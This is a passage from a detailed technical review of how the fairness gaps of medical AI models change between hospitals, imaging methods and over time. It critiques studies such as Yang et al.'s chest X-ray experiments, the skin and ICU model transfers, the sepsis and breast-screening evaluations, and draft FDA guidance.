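| Dataset | Location | Images | "No finding" | Pneumothorax | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | not recorded | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
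| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

About a fifth of the VinDr images show patients under 18, an age group missing from MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists labelled the VinDr images, while software labelled MIMIC-CXR from written reports. The fairness gap could therefore change from Boston to Hanoi because of differences in patient mix, equipment or labels, and the study cannot separate these causes.

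### AUROC carried over, but fairness did so inconsistently

For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation across models between overall AUROC on MIMIC-CXR and overall AUROC on the external data, and did the same for the fairness gap. The AUROC correlation was high in all 16, so models that performed better on MIMIC-CXR also tended to perform better at new hospitals, though their AUROC could still have been lower there.

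The correlation between internal and external fairness was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and sex and race combined. Across the 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, it was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in eight. Internal fairness was therefore informative more often than not, but a developer with only internal data could not know which combinations were the exceptions. Models on the Pareto front between fairness and AUROC at the first hospital were often no longer on it when tested on external data.

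The two extreme results are based on very different amounts of data. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists how common each finding is in each group. The figures below combine those rates with the group sizes in the MIMIC-CXR test split. The standard errors assume a TPR of 0.80 and independent images, so the true errors are probably larger.

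| | Effusion, age | Pneumothorax, sex and race |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | 80 or over / 18 to 40 | White men / Black women |
| Images with the finding | about 2,500 / 590 | about 790 / 75 |
| Standard error of the TPR gap | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| Correlation, internal and external gap | 0.98 | −0.50 |

The internal pneumothorax gap relies on only 75 positive images from Black women, so much of its variation could be noise. CheXpert, the only external dataset that records race, has about 270 positive images from Black women in total, or about 40 if the test used only a 15% split. But independent noise would move the correlation towards zero, not below it, so it cannot fully explain the −0.50.

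The P value for that correlation is 0.004, which implies that it was calculated from about 30 models. If those models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.73 to −0.18. But models trained by the same method resemble one another, so the effective number of models is smaller. The calculation also treats the patients as fixed, but another sample of Black women with pneumothorax could have given a different correlation.

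The strong result for age has another weakness, which is that Yang and colleagues merged the five external datasets into one to calculate these correlations. In the merged set, about 40% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 come from NIH. For patients aged 80 or over, about 1% come from NIH and nearly half come from PadChest. The external age gap is therefore partly a gap between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pooling problem in their own data. A correlation of 0.98 on the merged set does not show that the fairest models in Boston would also be the fairest in Bethesda (NIH) or Alicante (PadChest).

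Yang and colleagues repeated their internal analyses on skin and retinal images, but the external results all come from chest X-rays.

### How a gap changes between hospitals

A model's external gap depends on its internal gap and on how much its performance changes in each group. Let I₁ and I₂ be the two groups' rates at the first hospital, and E₁ and E₂ their rates at the second. Each external rate is the internal rate plus a change, so E₁ = I₁ + (E₁ − I₁), and likewise for group 2. Subtracting one from the other gives

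E₁ − E₂ = (I₁ − I₂) + [(E₁ − I₁) − (E₂ − I₂)]

or, in words, the external gap equals the internal gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes. This is true by definition for any measure. If both groups lose five points, the gap stays the same, however bad the loss is for patients.

The study's main example is an ordinary model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" and tested on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, its FPR was 0.1 percentage points lower for women than for men, so the model looked fair. On MIMIC-CXR, the FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women, so the model called ill women healthy more often than ill men. The rounded figures give a gap of 3.0 points (−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8), and rounding can only just account for the difference from 3.2.

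Sampling error probably doesn't explain this change. The MIMIC-CXR test split has about 15,000 X-rays of women with a finding and 17,000 of men. If the FPR were about 0.2, the standard error of the gap would be about half a percentage point. Doubling it to allow for repeated X-rays of the same patient would make it about one point.

The decomposition shows where the change occurred but not why. Ill women in Boston might have subtler disease than ill women at Stanford, or the software might mislabel the Boston women's reports more often. Yang and colleagues found that differences in how the shift affected each group contributed substantially to the external gap in every setting they decomposed.

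It also helps explain the correlations. If every model's gap changes by the same amount between hospitals, the internal and external gaps are perfectly correlated. If the changes differ between models but are unrelated to the internal gaps, a correlation of 0.98 means the changes vary about a fifth as much as the internal gaps do.

An equal change in every gap can also produce a negative correlation if the researcher ignores which group each gap favours, just as a shared sampling error can reverse a ranking. For example, three models might have gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00 in favour of older patients at the first hospital. If every gap shifts by 0.08 in favour of younger patients at the second hospital, the gaps become 0.02, −0.03 and −0.08, and the model that had no gap now has the largest. This could happen if a fairness method cancels a difference between groups that exists only at the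 first hospital, and it may explain some of the five negative correlations.

### Did the threshold stay the same?

Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the F1 score, which balances TPR against PPV, and they did so "separately for each dataset, task, algorithm and attribute combination". It is unclear whether "dataset" means the one used for training or the one used for testing.

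The difference could be large, because the best threshold for F1 depends on prevalence. Suppose a model predicts "no finding" with an AUROC of 0.85, and its scores for X-rays with and without findings follow normal distributions with equal spread. If 10% of X-rays have no finding, as in CheXpert, the best threshold for F1 gives an FPR of about 0.08. If 40% have none, as in MIMIC-CXR, the best threshold is lower, and the FPR rises to about 0.26, even though the model gives the same scores to the same kinds of patients.

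Refitting the threshold can also widen a gap between groups. If ill patients in one group score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than ill patients in the other, the FPR gap is about 1.5 percentage points at the first threshold and 3.4 at the second. In the study's example, the FPR rose by much less than refitting alone would suggest, so that threshold may have stayed fixed.

If the thresholds were refitted, the external results would apply to hospitals that adjust the model using their own labelled patient data. Such a hospital could measure the fairness gap directly and would have less need to predict it. If the thresholds were fixed, the results would apply to hospitals that install the model as delivered.

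### Choosing a model for a hospital nobody has tested

The selection experiment imitates a developer who has data only from MIMIC-CXR. It works as follows:

1. Keep the models whose overall validation AUROC is within 5% of the best ordinary model's.
2. Choose one of them by a rule that uses only internal data, such as the smallest fairness gap.
3. Measure the chosen model's fairness gap on an external dataset.
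4. Subtract the gap of the oracle's choice, the model with the smallest gap on that external dataset. The result is the excess gap.
5. Average the excess gap over all combinations of external dataset, task and attribute.

Of the 42 combinations, 16 come from CheXpert because it has all four tasks and all four attributes. NIH, PadChest and VinDr supply eight each because they do not record race, and SIIM supplies two because it covers only pneumothorax.

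Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model. Picking the model with the smallest internal fairness gap did not give the smallest excess gap. Two rules based on demographic encoding did better. Both pick the model whose features are worst at predicting the patient's group, but one measures this by accuracy and the other by AUROC.

A second comparison used the model with the smallest internal gap from each training method. DANN, which is designed to remove information about the patient's group, had the lowest average excess gap.

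The reported P values for these results are very small: 10⁻⁹³ for the accuracy rule against the smallest-gap rule, 2 × 10⁻¹² for the AUROC version, and 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training. The sizes of the differences appear only in a chart. Medical Xpress (2024), reporting on the study, described models trained with adversaries as "slightly" fairer on new patients than models trained with methods that protect the worst-off group.

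### What the P values measure

Yang and colleagues calculated the P values with a rank test on bootstrap results. They recalculated each rule's average excess gap on 1,000 resamples, then tested whether one rule's values tended to be lower than the other's. The P value from this test depends on the number of resamples, which a researcher can increase without collecting new data. With the same overlap between the two sets of values, 100 resamples would have given a P value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of 10⁻⁹³, and 10,000 would have given one below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

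If each rule had 1,000 values, the P values can be converted into a more useful number, which is how often a random value for one rule is lower than a random value for the other. This would be 50% if neither rule tended to have lower values.

| Comparison | Reported P value | First has the smaller excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group-prediction accuracy vs smallest gap | 10⁻⁹³ | 76% |
| Lowest group-prediction AUROC vs smallest gap | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |
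| DANN vs ordinary training | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |

If the bootstrap errors of the two rules were independent and roughly normal, 76% would correspond to an ordinary one-sided P value of about 0.24, which is not significant. The evidence could be stronger, because both rules are tested on the same external patients and some of their errors probably cancel. A paired comparison on the same resamples would account for this, unlike a rank test on two separate lists.

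The 42 combinations are also far from independent, because they come from five datasets in four places and all the models were trained on data from one hospital. Resampling patients within these datasets would show how precisely the study measured the rules' performance there, but not whether the same rule would perform best at another hospital. Yang and colleagues also used the same data to choose the best of the eight rules and to measure its performance, which tends to overstate how well it works. However, their internal results had given them a reason to expect a rule based on encoding to do well.

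Some combinations contain very little information. VinDr has about 44 images with pneumothorax. If the disease is equally common at every age, only about two show patients aged 80 or over, so the TPR in that group can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. This combination has the same weight in the average as effusion in CheXpert, which has tens of thousands of positive images. In small datasets, the oracle can also pick a model whose gap is near zero by luck. This inflates every rule's excess gap but does not favour one rule over another.

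Besides the removal of shortcuts, a simpler possible reason for the low-encoding rule's advantage is that encoding is usually measured more precisely than a TPR gap. A TPR gap uses only the patients with the disease in two groups, while the probe can use every X-ray with a recorded age or sex. In the earlier example with 100 diseased patients in the small group, the validation gap had a correlation of only 0.43 with the true gap. A precisely measured substitute with a correlation of 0.6 would be a better guide for choosing a model, even at the same hospital. Comparing the two rules on an internal test split would help to distinguish these explanations. If the low-encoding rule's advantage were just as large there, the change of hospital would explain little of it.

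Finally, the experiment scores rules only by the gap, so it cannot detect levelling down. Under the 5% limit, if the best ordinary model has an AUROC of 0.84, a model with 0.80 still qualifies and could be selected because it narrows the gap by serving the better-off group worse. Yang and colleagues report that the qualifying models performed satisfactorily overall on external data, but they do not report how each rule affected the worst-off group.

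The DANN result also differs from that of Zong and colleagues, who found that no fairness method was significantly better on external data than ordinary training. But they measured AUROC gaps and used a much more cautious significance test.

### The case against removing demographic information

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that training models to remove information about the patient's group from their features can create new bias, even though the result for low encoding suggests that developers should do this. They distinguish marginal invariance, where the features have the same distribution in every group, from class-conditional invariance, where the distributions match only among patients with the same diagnosis.

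Marginal invariance causes errors whenever a disease is more common in one group. If the features contain no trace of the group, a model with one threshold must call the same share of patients positive in both groups. Let that share be q, and let the prevalences be π₁ and π₂. The error rate in group 1 is at least |q − π₁|, because at least that many patients must have the wrong prediction, and in group 2 it is at least |q − π₂|. Whatever the value of q,

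error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

In MIMIC-CXR, 64% of X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 have no finding, compared with 23% at age 80 or over. If a model predicted "no finding" equally often in both groups, its error rates in the two groups would sum to at least 0.41. If it did so for 44% of each group, for example, it would call at least 27% of the ill older patients healthy, but might miss no illness in the younger group. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which models miss more illness in younger patients.

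Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem. It makes TPR and FPR equal across groups, and Parikh and colleagues prove that they stay equal at a new hospital if the groups' prevalences are all that changes. Their experiments on tabular data support this. But a model with this property generally cannot be calibrated in every group, and it may hide real differences in severity between patients with the same diagnosis.

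They tested both aims on CheXpert after removing half the positive images of women from both the training and test data. The table shows the results for edema (fluid in the lungs). The probe column gives the best AUROC for predicting sex from the features. The error-rate gap combines the differences in TPR and FPR between the sexes. The calibration gap is how much the sexes differ in how far the average score is from the actual rate of disease.

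| Training | Diagnostic AUROC | Probe AUROC | Error-rate gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| Marginal, weak | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| Marginal, medium | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Marginal, strong | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Class-conditional, strong | 0.834 | 0.596 | 0.016 | 0.072 |

Removing information about sex reduced the error-rate gap in every row, so on this measure the X-ray results do not show the harm the theory predicts. The harm appears in calibration, where scores under strong marginal training overstated women's risk by seven percentage points on average and understated men's by three. On four of five tabular datasets, strong marginal training did widen the error-rate gap, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31.

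In the table, the marginal model with the least encoding did not have the smallest error-rate gap, so a developer who selected for low encoding would not have picked the fairest marginal model. Going from medium to strong training barely lowered the probe's AUROC but more than doubled the error-rate gap. The results for enlarged hearts followed the same pattern.

Parikh and colleagues also question whether DANN works by removing demographic information. In their CheXpert experiments, probes could still recover sex from DANN's features with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for features from ordinary training. Yet DANN's error-rate gap for edema was only 0.033. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have seen a benefit because the methods removed only some of the information, and that this mild reduction usefully restrains training. Yang and colleagues measured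 encoding with logistic regression, which can miss information that a more flexible probe would find.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* uses CheXpert data to test two ready-made encoders. It removes the age, sex and race information that a linear probe can read from their features, then trains small classifiers on what remains. With BiomedCLIP, the gap in missed illness between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 fell from 0.167 to 0.054. With RAD-DINO, it fell from 0.136 to 0.101. Overall AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

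With BiomedCLIP, however, the model's rate of missed illness was 0.027 lower in patients aged 80 or over than in those aged 60 to 80 before the removal, and 0.035 higher afterwards. This is a small version of the reversal the theory predicts. Even this removal was incomplete, since a more flexible probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's features almost perfectly.

Neither study tests its CheXpert models at a new hospital. Parikh and colleagues gave the training and test data the same altered prevalence, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* tests on held-out patients from the training source. The two studies therefore neither replicate nor refute the finding that models with low internal encoding of demographics tend to have smaller external fairness gaps.

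The two sides also partly agree. Yang and colleagues chose the model with the lowest encoding only from those that still diagnosed well, and they accept that a model should use a patient's attribute where it really affects the disease. Parikh and colleagues object to removing all demographic information, but they also favour removing what a model does not need for accurate and fair diagnosis. They disagree mainly about whether low encoding is a good target in itself, and the CheXpert results suggest that beyond a certain point it is not.

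## Single models followed across hospitals and over time

A hospital about to install a diagnostic model needs to know how fair that particular model will be on its patients. Researchers can study this by taking one finished model, or one recipe for building models, and measuring its fairness gap again at other hospitals or on later patients. This shows how much the gap can change in practice, and it can cover many hospitals or a decade of patients, which would take a lot of computing with a grid of 3,456 models. But with only one model there is nothing to rank, so this method can't show whether the fairest model at one hospital would also be the fairest at another. As with the grid, patients, equipment and labels also tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the gap.

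### A skin model moved from the US to Colombia and Australia

An early example is *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), in which Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for everything else, from photographs and the patient's age and sex. The training set (12,024 cases), validation set (1,925) and test set (1,924) came from a US teledermatology service, where doctors diagnose from photographs. The researchers then ran the unchanged model on 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

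The table shows top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the model's three best guesses. Each accuracy is an average over ten copies of the model trained with different random seeds, and the number of cases is in brackets.

| Age | US test split | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% (563) | 81.9% (314) | 87.5% (1,434) |
| 30–44 | 88.4% (548) | 80.2% (340) | 77.6% (4,365) |
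| 45–64 | 88.9% (619) | 74.7% (419) | 68.4% (8,355) |
| 65–89 | 87.8% (194) | 69.0% (226) | 66.2% (7,401) |
| Gap, in points | 1.1 | 12.9 | 21.3 |

The age gap grew from 2.8 points in the US to 11.5 in Colombia and 16.5 in Australia if only the model's first guess counts. The Colombian figures leave out 544 children. The model did better on the children than on any adult group, although it had trained only on adults. Including them would widen the top-3 gap to 16.3 points.

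The US test set had only 194 cases from patients aged 65 or over, so the accuracy gap between the oldest and youngest groups is uncertain. Its standard error is about 2.7 points, and the true gap could have been several points. In Australia the standard error is only about one point, so chance cannot explain the 21-point gap. Accuracy for the youngest patients was one point lower in Australia than in the US, while accuracy for the oldest was 22 points lower.

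Other gaps in the same model changed little between countries. The difference between men and women was 1.2 points in the US, 0.8 in Colombia and 2.3 in Australia. The gap between skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, although the US test split had only 53 cases with the two darkest types. A developer who checked only sex and skin type would have concluded that fairness carried over.

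The overall age gap also combines very different gaps for individual conditions. For moles, accuracy fell with age in both the US and Australia, and the gap between age groups grew from 24 to 39 points. For seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths, the gap grew from 4 to 32 points, but accuracy was higher for older patients. Some of these groups are small, but a different mix of conditions cannot alone explain gaps that change within a single condition.

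### Testing which parts of the data have shifted

Schrouff and colleagues then tested what had changed between the datasets. They began with a causal diagram in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. For each variable, the test checks whether it still differs between the two datasets once its causes in the diagram have been balanced:

1. Compare age and sex directly, since nothing in the diagram causes them.
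2. For any other variable, train a classifier to tell from its causes alone which dataset a patient belongs to. For the skin condition, the causes are age and sex.
3. Use the classifier to weight the remaining patients, giving more weight to those whose age and sex are rare in their own dataset. The two weighted datasets then have the same mix of ages and sexes.
4. Compare the weighted averages of the variable with a t-test. Photographs have too many pixels for this, so compare the outputs of a model that predicts the condition from them.
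5. Repeat the process on resampled patients, combine the results into one p-value and correct for the number of tests.

Suppose eczema affects 30% of young patients and 10% of old patients in both datasets, but 80% of patients are young in the first dataset and 40% in the second. The raw eczema rates are 26% and 18%. After weighting, young and old patients count equally in both datasets, and both rates are 20%, so the difference in age explains the whole difference in eczema. If the weighted rates still differed, something other than age would have to contribute.

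Schrouff and colleagues checked the method by comparing random samples of the US data. It raised false alarms between 2% and 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. They also discarded some cases so that the acne patients were about ten years older. The tests correctly found changes in age and acne, and no change in the photographs.

On the real data, the tests detected changes in all three parts of the diagram, which is called a compound shift. The Colombian patients were slightly older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 rather than 40, and three of the 27 categories differed in frequency after weighting. The Australian patients had a median age of 58, and 25 categories differed. The photographs from both countries also differed from the US ones. For example, among older women with seborrhoeic keratoses, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US, five in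 Colombia and two in Australia.

The number of significant results is a poor measure of the size of a shift. The Australian dataset is nearly 12 times the size of the Colombian one, so the tests could detect much smaller differences in it. The tests also do not show how much each change contributed to the age gap. They cannot separate a change in disease from a change in labelling, and Schrouff and colleagues note that biopsies confirmed some of the Australian diagnoses, while the US diagnoses came from clinicians' opinions.

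More varied training data did not close the age gap. A new model trained with the Australian cases added had a gap of 11.4 points in Colombia. This figure seems to count only first guesses, for which the gap had been 11.5 points without the added cases.

### A correction that failed in cardiac units

Schrouff and colleagues also followed a model within one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether they will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They developed it on 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units, keeping a tenth for testing, and then applied it to 10,442 patients from the two cardiac units.

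The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were 5 points behind the best-served group in the general units and only 1 point behind it in the cardiac units. The gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. That change could easily be chance, since the general test split had fewer than 1,800 patients and its sex gap had a standard error of about 2 points.

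They then tried to remove the age gap. They used data from the general units to adjust the model's predictions so that the TPR and FPR would be equal across age groups. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, where the average difference in TPR and FPR also rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

This kind of adjustment still works when only the number of patients of each age changes, because the rates within each age group stay the same. But suppose the model's TPR is 0.10 too low for older patients in the general units, and the adjustment raises it by 0.10. If older cardiac patients don't have that shortfall, the same adjustment creates a gap of 0.10 in their favour.

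There were signs of this in the shift tests. After balancing for age and sex, five of 30 long-term illnesses differed in frequency between the two kinds of unit, as did treatments. The tests found no direct change in laboratory results or length of stay, but this is weak evidence because the classifier correctly identified the kind of unit from a patient's illnesses and treatments 87% of the time, which left few comparable patients to weight.

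Overfitting may also have contributed to the failure. In the general units, the adjustment reduced the difference in TPR and FPR to 0.00001. Even a perfectly fair model would not be expected to show a difference that small on 1,800 new patients, so the figure was probably measured on the patients used to fit the adjustment. Results on new patients from the general units would have shown how much of the failure was due to the move.

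Another remedy is to build the model only from inputs whose relationships are stable between places. Under a compound shift, this can rule out every input, as it did here, leaving a model that would give every patient the same prediction.

### Mortality models exchanged between ten hospitals

Moving a model from one place to another shows the effect of only one change, which may be unusual. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) studied many such moves in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, using US intensive care records. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays out of 179, trained a logistic regression at each to predict death in hospital from the same 14 inputs, and tested it at the others. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital and repeated the exercise on 100 random subsamples for each pair of hospitals.

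They also pooled hospitals into four US regions and exchanged models between the regions, this time using 5,000 stays from each. The minority group in the table combines African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, and the majority group is everyone else. The false negative rate is the share of deaths the model failed to flag. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme.

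| Median result | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the new site | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Calibration slope at the new site | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Difference in false negative rate between groups | 0.093 | 0.040 |
| Difference in calibration slope between groups | 0.159 | 0.104 |

Singh and colleagues found that AUROC typically fell slightly, but the middle half of results ranged from a fall of 0.065 to a rise of 0.032. The difference in false negative rates between the majority and minority groups ranged from 0.046 to 0.168, and the group it favoured varied between pairs of hospitals. Between regions, this difference fell by as much as 33% or rose by as much as 65% compared with the region where the model was trained. Singh and colleagues conclude that changes in AUROC and calibration do not reveal changes in fairness, so hospitals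 have to check fairness separately. They also conclude that pooling data from hospitals did not remove the disparities.

Sampling error could produce much of this. Suppose 6% of patients die, a fifth of those who die belong to the minority group, and the model misses a quarter of deaths in both groups. A test on 1,631 stays would include about 20 minority deaths, and the median difference in false negative rates would be about 0.07 by chance alone. With 5,000 stays it would be about 0.04, the same as the difference reported between regions. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients, so perhaps four or five minority deaths.

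For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the false negative rate was 6.4 percentage points higher in the minority group, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. They report a p-value of 10⁻⁵, but their test treats the 100 subsamples as independent data, so it does not settle whether the difference is real. Yang and colleagues' p-values have the same problem. The better calibration between regions is also hard to interpret, because those models had three times as much training data.

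A hospital may not be able to predict from its own records that a model will do badly there. Singh and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the data of every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the change in AUROC or calibration.

### The same eyes photographed in two ways

*FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024) kept the patients the same and changed only the imaging method, whereas in the studies above the patients changed along with the place. Its dataset has two retinal images of each of 10,000 patients at a US eye hospital, one derived from optical coherence tomography (OCT) and the other from a scanning laser ophthalmoscope. The researchers trained a model to detect glaucoma on the OCT-derived images of 8,000 patients, then tested it on both kinds of image for the other 2,000.

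| Test AUROC | First imaging method | Second imaging method |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.803 | 0.537 |
| Asian | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| Black | 0.730 | 0.511 |
| White | 0.815 | 0.524 |
| Race gap | 0.085 | 0.044 |

The race gap halved because the model had become almost useless for everyone. The gaps by sex and by Hispanic ethnicity also shrank. Tian, Wen and colleagues write that disparities generally get worse when the imaging method changes, but their glaucoma results show the opposite. When the task was to outline parts of the optic nerve, the gap between the sexes widened, for example from 0.003 to 0.018 in the overlap score for one structure, while some gaps by race and ethnicity narrowed.

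A training method designed to be robust to such changes raised the AUROC on the second kind of image to 0.672 and reduced the race gap to 0.009. But the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients was 0.119, larger than the 0.079 on the original images. Only 4% of the patients are Hispanic, or about 80 people in the test split, so the 0.119 gap is very uncertain.

The patients and their diagnoses were the same for both methods, so differences in patient mix or labels cannot explain these changes. Data from real hospitals rarely allow such a controlled comparison. For instance, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compares machines from three manufacturers using screening data from several sites, and the women examined on each machine may also differ.

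### Gaps that drift over ten years

A model can also stay in one health system while its patients change. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes over time by different amounts in different groups. The largest study of fairness drift so far is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). It uses data from 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to examine models that predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery.

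They trained the models on operations from 2013 and measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged. For the other, software monitored calibration across all patients and recalibrated the model when it detected a decline. This happened twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

The frozen pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell more for Black patients, and the gap grew. In 2013 the model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap presumably closed and reversed before it widened. A single check in the middle of that period might have found no gap. The readmission model also became less accurate, but its race gaps stayed stable.

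The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three frozen models, but the calibration gap narrowed in the mortality and pneumonia models. In the pneumonia model, it narrowed because calibration worsened for men and stayed the same for women.

Recalibration improved the models overall, but its effect on fairness was unpredictable. It returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size for readmission, reduced the gap's growth for mortality, and made no difference to it for pneumonia. It also improved the pneumonia model's calibration for both sexes, but more for men, so the calibration gap was larger than in the frozen model. A developer looking only at that gap would have rejected the update. Men had 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to all patients mostly fits men.

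The frozen models' accuracy may have fallen because patients' records changed faster than their outcomes. For example, the share of patients with kidney failure rose from 11.5% in 2013 to 14.6% in the later years, while the pneumonia rate stayed at 2.3%. A model that assigns higher risk to patients with kidney failure would then raise more false alarms. Davis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

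Even this dataset is small for some questions. Each quarter has about 3,700 operations on women. If 1% of them led to pneumonia, that is 37 cases, and a TPR of 0.60 would have a standard error of 0.08. Davis and colleagues detected drift mainly in accuracy and specificity, which depend on the many patients without complications. The rate of missed complications could also have drifted without showing up clearly.

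### Products already on the market

Hospitals mostly buy models rather than build them, and larger evaluations of these products have recently begun to include results for separate patient groups. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated an updated version of Epic Systems' software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to the company, 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025. The study covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

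| Health system | Visits | AUROC | Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | Sepsis cases in Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 137 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 53 |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 1,074 |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 560 |

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases differed so much across the four health systems that a single threshold would have caught very different shares of cases at each. The thresholds differed even though each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so strictly speaking the systems used four versions of one product.

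Wong and colleagues also compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance was closely associated with how common sepsis was in the group. Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so the groups probably differed in other ways, such as how ill the patients without sepsis were. The estimates are also more precise at some sites than at others. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the AUROC for Black patients has a standard error of about 0.006 at Emory and 0.033 in Oregon, so a gap of 0.05 would be obvious at Emory but easy to miss in Oregon.

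A study of a breast screening product offers a stricter test, because the software's version and thresholds were the same at every site. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) ran the software on 306,839 past screening examinations from three UK centres, none of which had supplied training data. Several of the researchers worked for the product's developers. They simulated replacing the second of two human readers with the software, with a human deciding whenever the software and the first reader disagreed.

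Under one version of this arrangement, cancers found per 1,000 examinations fell from 9.9 to 9.6 for White women and from 8.0 to 7.9 for other women. By age, they fell from 6.2 to 6.1 for women under 60 and from 10.2 to 10.0 for older women. All four results met the study's standard of being at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than two human readers. As with CheXzero and the radiologists, comparing software and humans on the same women accounts for cases being harder in some groups.

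But the human readers would also have corrected some of the software's mistakes, so the results describe the readers and software together better than the software alone. Only one centre recorded ethnicity, so even with a fixed product and 300,000 examinations, the study cannot show whether a gap between ethnic groups at one centre would recur at another.

In other breast screening studies, subgroups quickly become too small for precise comparisons. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports no notable differences between groups. In women from the most deprived areas, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first human reader's, but the interval ran from −10 to +24, so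 the study could not rule out that it was more than 5 points lower.

Group differences sometimes carry over to another hospital. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) describes a model that detects weak pumping of the heart from chest CT scans. On 8,110 scans from an outside hospital, the model performed best in men and in patients aged 65 or over, a pattern similar to that in its internal test.

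For most products, nobody outside the company can make even this comparison. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of radiology products gave both the number of patients and the results for any group defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined the information supplied with approved products in Japan and found no results by age, sex, ethnicity or individual hospital.

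## Guidance for developers and a worked selection procedure

Official and scholarly guidance for medical AI now covers subgroup results, independent test data and monitoring, but it gives little advice on how to choose one model from many candidates. The procedure below is one way to choose.

### US and EU rules

The main US document is the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which was published in January 2025 and is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version will also be non-binding.

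In the draft, the FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people who build the model and generally taking those data from hospitals that supplied no development data. It suggests using at least three US sites in different regions. The subgroup analysis should normally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital and equipment. A group needs enough patients for a statistically powered result only if the company makes a specific claim about that group. Other groups need only a reasonable number of patients, so a company could follow the advice and still be unable to tell a fairness gap of 0.10 from no gap.

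The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images before they reach the model. Some of those images may be hard cases, so a stricter filter can make the same model look more accurate. This could also hide a fairness gap. If a model detects 70 of a group's 100 diseased patients and the filter removes 10 of the 30 it misses, the group's TPR rises from 0.70 to 0.78, although the model still detects the same 70 patients. The FDA suggests recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as an error.

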